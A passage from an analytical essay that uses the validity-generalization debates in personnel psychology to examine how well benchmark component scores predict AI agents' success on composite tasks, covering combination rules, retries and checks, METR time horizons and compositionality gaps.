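In a 1983 report for the Department of Labor, Hunter used these methods to validate the battery for 12,000 jobs, most of which nobody had studied. The U.S. Employment Service's technical reports put the battery's validity at 0.5 or higher. In *GATB Validities*, a National Research Council committee reviewed the evidence and accepted the basic idea that validities found in some jobs carry over to others, but it put the average validity at only about 0.30, with about 90% of the jobs between 0.20 and 0.40.

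The committee's main objection was to the correction for range restriction. Hunter had no data on applicants, so he compared the spread of scores among workers in each job with the spread among workers in all the jobs combined. This in effect assumes that everyone in the workforce applies for every job, but people tend to seek jobs that suit them (the gravitational hypothesis). When the committee compared workers only with others in the same broad family of jobs, scores within a job were 85% to 93% as spread out as scores in the comparison group, versus 80% by Hunter's method. The committee did not doubt that range restriction lowers validities somewhat, but it made no correction because it had no data to estimate the size of the effect.

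It also thought a reliability of 0.60 for supervisors' ratings was poorly supported and preferred 0.80. Only 285 of the 755 studies had data on reliability, and only four compared ratings from different supervisors. The most common method was to ask the same supervisor to rate a worker twice, about two weeks apart, which makes ratings look more reliable than they are because the supervisor may remember the first rating.

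The figure was lower partly because of the corrections and partly because the committee had 264 studies from the 1970s and 1980s that Hunter hadn't used, and their raw validities were lower. The average had been 0.25 for all three kinds of test. It fell to 0.21 for the cognitive tests, 0.17 for the perceptual tests, and 0.13 for the tests of coordination and dexterity.

The committee considered several explanations for the drop, but found none that accounted for more than a small part of it. The mix of jobs had changed, but validities were lower even within the main job families. The older and newer studies used supervisors' ratings and training results in the same proportions. The newer studies had slightly less range restriction, which should have raised their validities. They also included more Black workers, for whom the tests predicted less well, but this could explain only a small part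 of the drop. Some newer studies pooled workers from several employers, whose standards might differ, but validities were about the same when the committee analyzed each employer separately. The committee called the drop "a mystery" and warned against assuming that validities from old jobs would hold in future ones.

This matters more for the second premise than the dispute over corrections does. Researchers can rerun a correction with better figures, but nobody could tell the Employment Service whether validities would keep falling.

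### Why the estimate fell from 0.51 to 0.31

Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of hiring research became the standard reference, and its best-known figure was a validity of 0.51 for cognitive ability as a predictor of job performance. In 2022, the psychologist Paul Sackett and three colleagues lowered this to 0.31. They lowered the estimates for some other hiring methods by as much, including unstructured interviews and work samples, in which applicants perform part of the job. They objected to how researchers had applied the range restriction formulas, not to the formulas themselves.

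*Revisiting the Design of Selection Systems* (2023), by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, explains how meta-analysts overcorrected many studies for range restriction. In a predictive study, applicants take the test, and researchers later measure the performance of those who were hired. In a concurrent study, current employees take the test. Normally only predictive studies show how much narrower the employees' scores are than the applicants', so meta-analysts took the average degree of restriction from those studies and used it to correct all of them. But about 80% of the studies were concurrent, and the employees in these had usually been hired without the test in question, so hiring should have narrowed their scores much less. The correction therefore inflated the results of the concurrent studies.

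This step changes the estimate substantially. With a reliability of 0.60, which Sackett and colleagues used, an observed validity of 0.24 becomes 0.31. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, report that Hunter's correction took employees' scores to be 67% as spread out as the workforce's. Adding that correction raises 0.31 to 0.44, most of the way to 0.51. The two estimates also draw on different sets of studies, which may explain the rest of the gap.

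The revision changes the advice to employers. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of a combination of six common hiring methods with and without the cognitive test. With the old estimates, removing the test lowered validity from 0.66 to 0.46, so leaving it out looked like a serious mistake. With the new estimates, removing it lowered validity only from 0.61 to 0.56.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, replied that the range of test scores can be heavily restricted in concurrent studies too. If an employer hired people on some other basis that correlates strongly with the test, their scores will be similar even though none of them took the test when applying. They argue that a correlation as high as 0.90 is plausible, and that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer is not extreme. They also say that Sackett et al.'s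 choice of correction formula made the effect of this restriction look too small.

Sackett and his colleagues replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023). They support correcting concurrent studies when the necessary information exists, but most study reports don't say how the employees were originally hired. They accept that heavy restriction can occur but consider it uncommon. They prefer a modest underestimate to a correction based on the wrong studies.

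Other evidence comes from comparing predictive and concurrent studies, but it is hard to interpret. Cucina and Hayes cite an earlier finding that observed validities averaged 0.23 in predictive studies and 0.21 in concurrent ones, which suggests that range restriction was similar in both. The 1989 committee had also found no consistent difference, but it didn't know whether employers in the "predictive" studies had used the battery to choose whom to hire. If they hadn't, range restriction could have been similar because it was small in both kinds of study. In *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, Sackett and colleagues concede that they had contributed to loose use of the terms "predictive" and "concurrent".

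Cucina and Hayes object instead that supervisors' ratings are a poor measure of performance, and I think this objection deserves more weight. Using older data, they calculated that general mental ability had a validity of 0.49 for hands-on tests of job tasks and 0.27 for supervisors' ratings. Neither figure was corrected for range restriction.

On this view, people disagree about whether cognitive ability matters largely because they disagree about what counts as doing a job well. Sackett and colleagues say that hands-on tests probably measure the best people can do for a short time while being watched, whereas their usual performance also depends on effort. They leave each organization to decide which to select for. Cucina and Hayes doubt that the two kinds of performance differ so sharply.

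In *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions* (2023), Schoen would prefer not to use corrected validities at all. The corrections assume, for example, that the errors in a study are unrelated. If they are related, a researcher may correct for the same problem twice. Schoen also points out that the applicant pool could mean everyone who saw the advertisement, everyone who applied, or only those with the right qualifications, and that each definition gives a different spread of scores and so a different corrected validity. The argument over cognitive tests continues, and several of Sackett's critics defended the tests again in Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues' *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025).

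### A lower figure for this century

The studies behind the 0.51 estimate were all at least 50 years old. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pools 153 samples of 40,740 people altogether, all from this century. The mean observed validity was 0.16. It rose to 0.22 after the researchers corrected for unreliable performance measures, and for range restriction in the predictive studies only.

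Critics of Sackett's approach to range restriction will consider 0.22 too low, but the correction can't explain why the observed figure is also lower than the 0.25 average observed in Hunter's studies. The reason is unsettled. Sackett and colleagues mention the possibility that there are now fewer manufacturing jobs and more work in teams, so performance includes cooperation and other things that depend less on cognitive ability. Cucina and Hayes find this puzzling because jobs have also become more complex, and cognitive tests have generally predicted performance better in complex jobs.

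### Whether the remaining spread is small enough

A test can have a useful average validity and still be useless in some workplaces. Schmidt and Hunter hypothesized in 1977 that, for a given kind of job and ability, a test's true validity is the same in every workplace. Fewer psychologists accept this than accept the much weaker claim that a test will usually be of some use in a new setting.

Schmidt and colleagues tested it by refining their methods on a large database. The refinements raised the share of variation attributed to artifacts from 70% to 82%, and cut the remaining standard deviation from 0.150 to 0.106. They listed six further artifacts that they couldn't correct for, such as errors in the original calculations, and concluded that the true standard deviation might be close to zero. But small real differences between settings could also explain the remaining variation, and these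 results can't distinguish them from uncorrected artifacts.

They had better evidence from studies designed to avoid such errors. In three projects, a single research team used the same tests and performance measures in many organizations, and on average artifacts accounted for all the variation. Two other analyses covered repeated studies in a single setting, where situational specificity implies that validity should stay constant. The results varied about as much as results from different settings usually do. This is strong evidence against the old belief that a small local study reveals a test's true validity in that workplace.

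Tett and colleagues argued in 2017 that the remaining spread is still often too wide to justify generalizing. The main counterargument, from Schmidt and colleagues' 1993 paper, is that the calculated spread overstates the real one because some artifacts always escape correction. The disagreement is partly about purpose, since an employer who only wants a test to be better than nothing may be able to accept a wider spread than one who needs to know how much better it is.

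The spread also depends on the hiring method. In Sackett and colleagues' figures, structured interviews, which put the same planned questions to every applicant, have the highest mean validity, 0.42, but an 80% credibility interval from 0.18 to 0.66. Questionnaires about applicants' life history, scored by which answers have gone with good performance, have a slightly lower mean of 0.38, but their interval starts at 0.26, so a cautious employer might prefer them. Some of the variation probably arises because a label such as "structured interview" covers tools of very different quality, so the spread may shrink as researchers divide the tools into narrower types.

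Sackett and colleagues point to Bayesian methods, which can combine pooled results with an employer's local study, weighting each by its precision. Suppose an employer starts from the figures for this century, a mean observed validity of 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.09 after removing sampling error. A local study of 68 employees then finds a validity of 0.40. Sampling error in a study of that size has a standard deviation of about 0.12, so the local result gets a little over a third of the weight, and the combined estimate is 0.25. If the pooled studies had varied more, the local result would get more weight.

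### What the assumptions become for AI systems

The psychologists in these disputes studied human workers, so applying their methods to AI systems relies on an analogy. The systems correspond to employees, benchmark scores to test scores, and success at a composite task, such as settling claims, to job performance.

The sampling formula assumes that the N people in a study are independent of one another. AI systems often aren't, because developers release several versions of one model, train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, and build many products on the same model. Consider a study of 60 systems from ten families of six, where systems in the same family have a correlation of 0.8 on both the benchmark and the composite task. A standard approximation for grouped data gives an effective sample size of 60 / (1 + 5 × 0.8 × 0.8), or about 14 independent systems. For a true validity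 of 0.25, the standard deviation due to chance is then about 0.26, compared with 0.12 for 60 independent systems.

This can mislead an evaluator in either direction. An evaluator who counts 60 systems will subtract too little chance variance and may mistake noise for real differences between tasks. But if every study tests the same few well-known models, the studies share the same sampling error, so their results will agree more closely than those of independent studies, and validity will seem to generalize better than it does. Evaluators could check for this by fitting the prediction without any of one developer's models, then testing it on those models.

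Range restriction raises a different problem, because AI systems have no natural applicant pool. Suppose that a benchmark correlates 0.80 with success at handling claims across all available systems. If the standard deviation of scores among the leading systems is only a third as large, the range restriction formula implies a correlation of about 0.41 among them. Both figures are correct, but an insurer choosing between leading systems needs the lower one, because correcting it upward would describe a choice among all systems. Adding old and weak models to a study can likewise raise a benchmark's correlation without making it any better at separating the systems that someone might buy.

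The formula may also be wrong for AI systems near the top of the scale. It assumes a straight-line relationship between test scores and performance on the larger task, with the same amount of scatter at every score. When many systems score close to 100%, their scores have little room to rise, even if their performance on the larger task still differs.

Criterion unreliability is easier to deal with. A psychologist can seldom get a dozen supervisors to rate one employee, but an evaluator can run an AI system on the same claims many times and have several people check the results. Averaging over the runs removes much of the noise that psychologists have to correct for statistically. But each customer gets only one run. If the agent settles the burst pipe claim correctly seven times out of ten, the variation between runs is part of its performance, and correcting for it would make the prediction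 look more useful to that customer than it is.

It's also unclear how long a validity estimate stays accurate. Among human workers, the observed validity of cognitive tests fell over several decades, and psychologists still disagree about why. A benchmark's validity for AI systems could change much faster. For example, a developer might train a new model on tasks that resemble the benchmark, which could raise the model's score without making it better at handling claims.

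The result of the Bayesian calculation depends heavily on whether the evaluator assumes that validity can change between generations of systems. Suppose that studies of older systems give a benchmark a mean validity of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that a study of 14 independent new systems then finds a validity of 0.20. If the evaluator assumes that the new systems belong to the same population as the older ones, the combined estimate is 0.50. If the evaluator adds a further standard deviation of 0.20 to allow for change between generations, the estimate is 0.35. The evaluator can't estimate that further standard deviation from the older studies unless they cover several generations and report each one separately.

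## Rules for combining component scores

Even with a complete list of components and a valid test for each, an evaluator still has to turn several scores into one prediction. The third premise is that the evaluator knows the right formula. Three simple candidates are the weighted sum, the product and the minimum, and they can disagree about which system is best. Here are three claims agents with different strengths:

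| Agent | Extraction | Finding the clause | Calculation | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 72.9% | 90% |
| B | 100% | 100% | 72% | 90.7% | 72% | 72% |
| C | 99% | 99% | 75% | 91% | 73.5% | 75% |

The average, a weighted sum with equal weights, puts C first and A last. The product also puts C first, but puts B last. B's perfect reading makes up for its weak arithmetic in the average but helps much less in the product, which would be zero for an agent that could not calculate at all, however well it read. The minimum puts A well ahead of both B and C because it depends only on each agent's weakest skill.

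A weighted sum suits work in which each task adds separately to the total. If a clerk files letters well but handles phone calls badly, the filing still counts. Most jobs are like this over a year. The usual measures of job performance are also additive, from the military's hands-on tests to supervisors' ratings, which blend good and bad work into one number. Psychologists also mostly want to rank applicants, and a sum usually ranks people in nearly the same order as a product would, unless their skills are very uneven. Since test scores explain little of the variation in job performance, researchers would probably struggle to tell the two rules apart.

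The minimum component score is a suitable prediction when the slowest step limits the whole task. Suppose each claim requires reading one letter, finding one clause and calculating one payment. If an agent can do these steps in parallel, at 90 letters, 60 clauses and 80 payments an hour, it will settle 60 claims an hour. Safety evaluators reason similarly when they argue that one missing ability would block a dangerous project.

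Settling a single claim correctly differs from both because the agent has to get every step right. Many tasks for AI agents also require this. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a booking for the wrong day is useless even if the hotel and price are right.

### When every step has to succeed

Suppose each of agent A's three steps succeeds on 90 claims out of 100 and fails on the other ten. If the failures all fall on different claims, the agent settles 70% of claims correctly. It can't do worse, because there are only 30 failures in total. If the failures all fall on the same ten claims, the agent settles 90% correctly. It can't do better, because each step fails on ten. If the failures are independent, the agent reads 90% of claims correctly, finds the right clause for 90% of those, and calculates correctly for 90% of what remains, so it settles 72.9% correctly.

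Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves the general version as part of a theory of how to build reliable problem-solvers from unreliable ones. If step i succeeds with probability pᵢ, then

1 − Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) ≤ overall success ≤ the smallest pᵢ

and overall success equals the product of the pᵢ if the errors are independent. The lower bound starts from 100% and subtracts every failure rate. It therefore ranks systems exactly as a plain average does, since both depend only on the total of the failure rates. The difference is in the level. Agent A's average is 90%, but its guaranteed success rate is only 70%.

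How useful the bounds are depends on the number of steps and their reliability. For ten steps that each succeed 99% of the time, overall success lies between 90% and 99%, and multiplying the step success rates gives 90.4%, just above the lower bound. For ten steps at 90%, the bounds are 0% and 90%, which is too wide a range to be much use to the evaluator, and multiplying gives 35%.

The bounds can also distinguish a failure of the third premise from a failure of the fourth, which is that a skill works as well inside the larger task as it does alone. The agent in the earlier example scores 95%, 90% and 98% on the three skills but settles only 75% of claims. These scores give bounds of 83% and 90%, so if the sample of claims is large, no pattern of errors could produce 75% while the component rates still held. Either a skill got worse inside the task, or the claims required something that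 nobody tested. If the agent had settled 87%, a wrong combination rule would have been enough to explain the difference from the 84% that multiplication predicts.

These bounds assume that a mistake in any component makes the final result wrong. But if the policy capped payments for electronics at $200, an agent that read the laptop's age as two years instead of four would still pay the right amount, because the laptop would be worth more than $200 at either age. Such harmless mistakes can raise the success rate above what the bounds allow.

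### Dependence between steps

Multiplying the steps' success rates always gives the exact overall success rate if each rate is conditional, meaning it is measured only on cases where all earlier steps succeeded. Suppose an agent processes 10,000 claims. It reads 9,000 correctly (90%), finds the right clause for 8,550 of those (95%), and calculates the right payment for 8,208 of those (96%). The product 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.96 is 82.08%, which must equal the overall success rate because each rate after the first is a share of the previous step's successes.

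Each step in this example could still have an overall success rate of 90%. The agent might find the right clause for 450 of the 1,000 claims it misread, which brings its total of correct clauses to 9,000 out of 10,000. It might likewise calculate correctly on 792 of the 1,450 claims where it had already made a mistake. An evaluator who knew only the three overall rates would multiply them and predict 72.9%, about nine percentage points too low.

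Conditional rates come from runs of the whole task, but an evaluator who has those runs can simply count the successes. An evaluator without them could approximate the conditional rates by giving the agent a correct extraction and testing only the later steps. That removes the effect of earlier mistakes, but the test also includes claims with smudged receipts and confusing letters, which the agent would often have failed at the first step. Claims that the agent processes correctly in the early steps tend to be easier, so the approximation may still be too low.

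Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, worked out how far the product of overall rates can stray, and in which direction. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ whose outcomes have correlation ρ,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With both rates at 90%, this is 0.81 + 0.09ρ. In the claims example, reading and clause-finding have a correlation of 0.5, which gives the 85.5% that pass both steps. The correlation can rise to 1 but can't fall below about −0.11, because rare failures seldom coincide even by chance, so they can't coincide much less often than that. When success rates are high, the product can therefore be too low by much more than it can be too high.

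When two steps each succeed 50% of the time, multiplying their success rates can give an estimate that is much too low or much too high. Lin and colleagues imagine two steps that depend on the same coin toss. If both succeed on heads, the pair succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the pair never succeeds. The product is 25% in both cases.

For longer tasks, correlations between pairs of steps are not enough. What counts is the correlation ρₖ between success at step k and success at all the earlier steps together. If Rₖ₋₁ is the probability that all earlier steps succeeded, the conditional rate qₖ exceeds the overall rate pₖ by

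qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁)

If ρₖ is zero or positive at every step, each conditional rate is at least as high as the overall rate for that step, so the product of the overall rates is a lower bound on the real success rate. The last factor also explains why long tasks are hard to predict. It is 0.33 when 90% of runs are still intact and 3 when only 10% are, so the same mild correlation moves the conditional rate nine times as far late in a task as near the start.

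I would expect positive correlations between steps, because a badly written letter makes several steps harder at once and an early misreading leads to later mistakes. Lin and colleagues tested this with ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores through a series of actions. For both models they tried, success at a step correlated positively with success at all earlier steps, and the product understated real success beyond the first few steps. Their evidence from chains of questions is much weaker, since only one of four conditions showed a positive correlation, and its confidence interval barely excluded zero. I would give the game more weight because its steps use the results of earlier actions, as the steps of a claim do. Negative correlations are also possible. For example, long, detailed letters might make extraction harder but the choice of clause easier.

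The result uses each step's overall success rate within the task. Scores from separate tests can be higher than these rates, and then their product can overestimate success on the whole task even when every correlation is positive. So the result justifies treating the product of component scores as a cautious estimate only if each skill is at least as reliable within the task as in its separate test.

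### Several attempts

An evaluator may let a system try a task more than once, and the number of attempts changes the calculation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, give an example with two subproblems that a system solves half the time each, independently. One run solves both with probability 0.25. With two runs, the chance that at least one of them solves both is

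1 − (1 − 0.25)² = 43.75%

If the system instead gets two attempts at each subproblem separately, it solves each with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%, and both with probability

0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25%

The difference of 12.5 percentage points consists of cases in which one run solves only the first subproblem and the other solves only the second. Combining the two runs would give a complete solution, but neither run succeeds by itself.

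This can mislead an evaluator who multiplies component scores based on several attempts. The product becomes a worse prediction as the number of attempts increases. When success rates are low, the actual success rate is roughly the product divided by the number of attempts. For example, if two subproblems each have a 1% success rate per attempt and the scores allow ten attempts, the product predicts 0.91% success, but the chance that at least one of ten complete runs succeeds is only 0.10%. Evaluators can avoid this error by multiplying single-attempt scores first and then accounting for repeated attempts.

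Even then, the formula assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Liu and colleagues tested eight reasoning models on 250 pairs of mathematics problems. On average, a single run solved both problems for 8.2% of pairs. If every pair had an 8.2% chance of being solved on each run, 32 independent attempts would solve 94% of them. The models had between 32 and 128 attempts but solved only 33.3%, probably because pairs differ greatly in difficulty and most extra attempts go to pairs that a model can hardly ever solve.

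On longer tasks, too, an agent's attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, runs each agent six times on each of its software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always solved around a third of these tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it solved about two thirds of them at least once in six attempts. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, that figure would have been 98%.

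### Checking, retrying and repairing

Repeated attempts help in practice only if someone can recognize a good one. Checking after each step lets the agent redo a failed step right away and keep its earlier work. The claims agent could check an extraction by adding up the items and comparing the sum with the total on the receipt.

Aksu gives a formula for the benefit of checking a step's result. If a check passes correct results with probability β and wrong ones with probability α, the odds that a passed result is correct are the original odds multiplied by β/α. For example, a step with a 90% success rate has odds of 9 to 1. If the check passes 95% of correct results and 20% of wrong ones, the odds rise by a factor of 4.75 to about 43 to 1, so about 97.7% of the results that pass are correct.

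Suppose agent A can now make up to three attempts at each of its three steps, moving on as soon as a result passes the check. A single attempt passes 87.5% of the time, so all three fail only about once in 500 times. The agent then completes each step correctly with probability 97.5% and the whole claim with probability 92.8%, up from 72.9% without checks. This is above the earlier upper bound of 90% because that bound applied to the original steps. Checking and retrying make the steps more reliable, so the bounds have to be recalculated.

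The calculation assumes that the check's errors are independent of the agent's. That is doubtful when the same model does the work and checks it, because a model that misunderstands a clause may well approve work based on that misunderstanding. If wrong work passes the check as often as correct work, passing doesn't change the odds that the work is correct.

More retries can't compensate for a poor check. They make the agent less likely to run out of attempts, but they don't remove wrong results that pass the check. In the example, the success rate of a step can't exceed 97.7% however many attempts the agent has. That is fine for three steps, but at that rate the agent would complete a 100-step task correctly only about 10% of the time.

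Liu and colleagues turn this into a requirement. Suppose that each attempt fails the check with probability at most ρ, that a result which passes is wrong with probability at most α (their α, unlike Aksu's, is the error rate among accepted results), and that the agent has R attempts at each of N steps. The probability of completing every step correctly is then at least

[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

To guarantee that an agent has a 95% chance of completing 100 steps correctly, no more than about one accepted result in 2,000 may be wrong. If the checks are good enough, the number of extra attempts can be modest. In one hypothetical example, half of all attempts fail the check, at most one accepted result in 5,000 is wrong, and the agent has up to 12 attempts per step. It completes all 100 steps correctly more than 95% of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. A stricter check usually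 rejects more correct results too, so the agent needs more attempts.

An agent repairs an error, rather than retrying, when it goes back to a step it had already accepted. For example, a careful agent will reread the receipts if the calculated payment is larger than the customer's loss. A failed step then no longer means a failed task, so multiplying the step success rates may give too low a prediction. Whether repair is possible depends partly on the action. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person. A claims agent can correct a misread receipt until it pays, but afterwards the insurer has to ask for the money back. To predict success, an evaluator therefore needs to know where the irreversible steps are, and component scores don't contain that information.

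### The length of a task as a count of chances to fail

An agent's steps are often not listed anywhere, but the length of the task may serve as a substitute, since longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. METR's researchers measure length by how long a task takes a skilled human. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes successfully half the time. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, and the agent usually finishes such tasks much faster than a human does.

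Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, its success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the product rule with equal, independent steps that must all succeed. The product is the same whether an hour-long task is divided into six ten-minute steps or sixty one-minute steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks would complete 64% of two-hour tasks.

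Under this rule, an agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as that horizon, 90% of the time on tasks about a seventh as long, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long.

Ord fitted the rule by eye to METR's data for six agents and found that it did about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. But the 80% horizons were shorter than it predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, for which the rule predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, but METR's estimate was 15. The gap was larger for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, where the rule predicts 44 minutes.

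Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after another researcher's reanalysis of METR's data. The reanalysis used a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

where λ sets the time scale and k sets how the risk of failure changes as the task proceeds. A k of 1 is the constant rate, and a lower k means that the risk declines. Every AI agent had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and humans had about 0.37. With a k of 0.6, GPT-5's predicted 80% horizon is 21 minutes, much closer to the measured 25. On tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, an agent would succeed 35% of the time instead of 25%.

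The failure rate may decline during a task because agents get more reliable once they have understood it, or because they notice and repair earlier mistakes. But the decline can also appear when every task has a constant failure rate, as Ord pointed out in 2025. If an agent completes 90% of one kind of one-hour task and 10% of another, its average is 50%. On two-hour tasks of the same kinds, it would complete 81% and 1%, for an average of 41%, which is far above the 25% given by squaring the one-hour average. This is the positive dependence that makes the product rule conservative. An agent that completes the first hour is probably working on the easier kind of task, so its chances in the second hour are better than average.

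METR's data show a lot of this dependence. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. When a model attempted the same task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases. A curve of METR's type with independent runs predicts about 60%. Task length predicts average success well, but a single earlier run of the same agent on a particular task may be a better guide to how it will do on that task.

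They also found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI models, while outside this range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the length. This is hard to reconcile with a constant failure rate. Under that assumption, an agent that completed 95% of two-minute tasks should complete only 46% of 30-minute tasks, since these contain 15 times as many chances to fail. A task may take a human longer because it involves more typing or one hard idea that takes time to find, and neither adds steps at which an agent might fail.

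METR's own curve makes no assumption about steps. It is a logistic curve, in which the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the length rises:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t)

Here a reflects the agent's ability and b how quickly success declines. Ord reports that this curve fits slightly better than the Weibull.

METR published its latest measurements on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The earlier tasks had become too short for the best models, and METR had warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that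 models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. When Ord proposed the constant rate in 2025, METR put the best model's task length at under an hour and the doubling time at seven months.

Task length predicts performance less well when the task depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The human completion times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative analysis. ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

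The choice of rule matters most for the high success rates that many users need. If an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours had a constant failure rate, it would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to 35 minutes. With a Weibull curve and a k of 0.6, the limit would be about two minutes. Ord estimates that the 99% horizon is 20 times as long on METR's curve as on the Weibull, although the two fit the available data almost equally well. METR's staff say that measuring the 99% horizon directly would take many more tasks, most of them very short. So an insurer whose claims take an adjuster 20 minutes each can't tell from a 50% horizon of 40 hours whether an agent would settle 99% of them correctly, even if claims were as hard for the agent as software tasks of the same length.

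## Whether a skill works as well inside a larger task

Every rule for combining scores relies on the fourth premise, that a skill works as well inside the larger task as it does alone. The composition gap between predicted and observed success isn't enough to test this premise, because the size of the gap depends on the rule. For the claims agent that settles 75% of claims, the gap is nine percentage points if the evaluator multiplies the component scores and 15 if they take the lowest. More direct experiments measure the same skill twice, once alone and once alongside other work.

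### Questions that need two facts

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues used a similar name, the "compositionality gap", for a narrower problem. They gave GPT-3 models questions that require two facts, where the first is needed to find the second. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines this gap as the proportion of examples where a model answers both single questions correctly but gets the combined question wrong. Using this measure means assuming that a model with both facts should always get the combined answer right. The composition gap, by contrast, can be calculated with any combination rule and for any kind of composite task.

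Small models still have a large compositionality gap. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models with one to two billion parameters answered at least 19 of 20 single questions of each kind, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. When they were wrong, they typically gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

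The measure can count unreliable knowledge as a failure to combine facts. Suppose a model answers each single question correctly 80% of the time, at random, and combines facts perfectly. It will get both single questions right in 64% of cases. In 36% of those cases it will still fail the combined question, because it has to produce both facts again. *Composition Collapse* (2026) raises this objection and counts only failures on facts that a model can reproduce reliably. Even then, models from two training recipes differed by less than two percentage points in their reliability on single facts but by more than 40 points in how often they failed to combine them.

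Two other early studies are often cited alongside Press and colleagues. *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, found that performance can degrade as a calculation combines more steps. *Skill-Mix* (2024) tested whether models could write a text that used several specified skills at once. The models in all three studies are now old, and later results are mixed. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found failure rates of up to 18% on two-step questions when the model had answered both parts correctly. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions correctly without writing down any reasoning. One question was which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Newer models are not always better at this. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, which was better than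 its successor, Opus 4.5.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that a model often retrieves the correct intermediate answer in its earlier layers but doesn't use it in the later ones. This may explain part of the problem. Most reasoning systems avoid this by writing out the intermediate answer, but they can still lose accuracy when they have several things to do.

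### Ten questions in one prompt

In a two-step question, a failure could come from the link between the steps. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, removed that link by using unrelated questions. They selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of them in one prompt without changing their wording. They graded each answer separately, so they could measure performance on each question and not just how often the model got everything right.

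All eight models lost accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 5 lost about seven percentage points when given ten questions at once. The researchers measured this loss against new attempts at the questions alone, so it doesn't simply reflect lucky answers in the selection round.

A loss of seven points per question matters more if every answer has to be right. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 99% to 92% on each of ten questions and its errors are independent. Its chance of getting all ten right falls from 90% to 43%. An evaluator who multiplied the scores from separate tests would predict 90%.

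Li and colleagues also tried groups of six on GPQA-Diamond questions that they had not selected in this way. Opus 5 then lost less than one point, while other models lost far more:

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with six in one prompt | Change in output length per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.5% | 88.7% | −18% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 83.2% | 79.2% | −36% |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.5% | 51.8% | −67% |
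| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 49.1% | 23.6% | −80% |

The two results for Opus 5 are compatible. Six questions are less demanding than ten, and only one of the tests was limited to questions that the model almost always gets right alone. Scores on those questions can hardly improve, so any change is likely to be a loss. On unselected questions, the model may get some right in the group that it usually gets wrong alone, which offsets part of the loss. The seven-point loss is the better guide to whether a reliable skill stays reliable, and the smaller loss is the better guide to the average score on a mixed set.

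### Less reasoning for each task

The models wrote less reasoning per question as the number of questions grew, though nobody had told them to. For the seven open-weight models, whose reasoning the researchers could examine in detail, the relationship was approximately

reasoning per task with k tasks / reasoning for the task alone = kᵐ

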